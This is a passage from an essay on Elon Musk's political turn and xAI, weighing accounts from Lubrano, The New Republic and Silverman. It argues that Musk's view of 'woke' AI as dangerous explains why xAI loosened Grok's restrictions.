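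xAI may also not be far enough ahead to influence how others build AI. The interviewer in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* credited Musk with a cutting-edge model. But Morris and Criddle reported in a 2026 article, listed in gwern.net's *‘Elon Musk’ directory*, that he was pushing out more of xAI's founders as its work on coding faltered and it struggled to keep pace with rivals.

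Other writers attribute the change to politics, though they disagree about when it happened. Stein Lubrano, in *How Twitter broke Elon’s mind*, argues that the platform came to dominate Musk after he took it over. One of her examples is Musk's February 2023 post about the Super Bowl. According to the newsletter Platformer, it got far fewer views than President Biden's, and Musk had engineers change the algorithm to promote his own posts. She also thinks his odd sleeping hours exposed him to a lot of British material and drew him into British culture wars.

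The New Republic replies, in effect, that there was no change to explain, since Musk's politics had long been clear and many other technology billionaires shared them. Jacob Silverman, who wrote the book on Silicon Valley's move to the right that Walker reviewed, takes a position in between. In an interview for Phoenix Project's *Gilded Rage* (2026), he called these men's motives "a blend" of ideology and self-interest, and said some were more ideological from the start.

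Musk founded xAI more than a year before he endorsed Trump, so politics can't explain why he did it. Politics didn't stop him talking about the danger of AI either. The Illiberalism Studies Program's *Dark Shadows Under the Ivory Tower* notes that he ranks AI and falling birth rates as much greater risks to civilisation than global warming. But politics does seem to have changed his idea of what an unsafe AI looks like. In December 2022, two months after buying Twitter, he wrote that training AI to be woke, which he equated with lying, was deadly. If he believes that, loosening Grok's restrictions is a safety measure, and much of xAI's conduct in 2025 looks more like a mistake about where the danger lies than like hypocrisy. That mistake also happened to suit his politics and his business.

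Musk has since expressed some regret about politics, though not about Grok. In The Economist's *An interview with Elon Musk*, recorded after SpaceX's flotation in 2026, he said he "got a little too involved". His spending doesn't suggest he has withdrawn from politics. Catzeflis (2026), in *Trump has been cut down to size*, calls him by far the biggest donor of the 2026 midterm elections and says he spent $474 million on races in Texas and lost. That figure comes from an opinion newsletter that gives no source, so it needs checking against the official filings.
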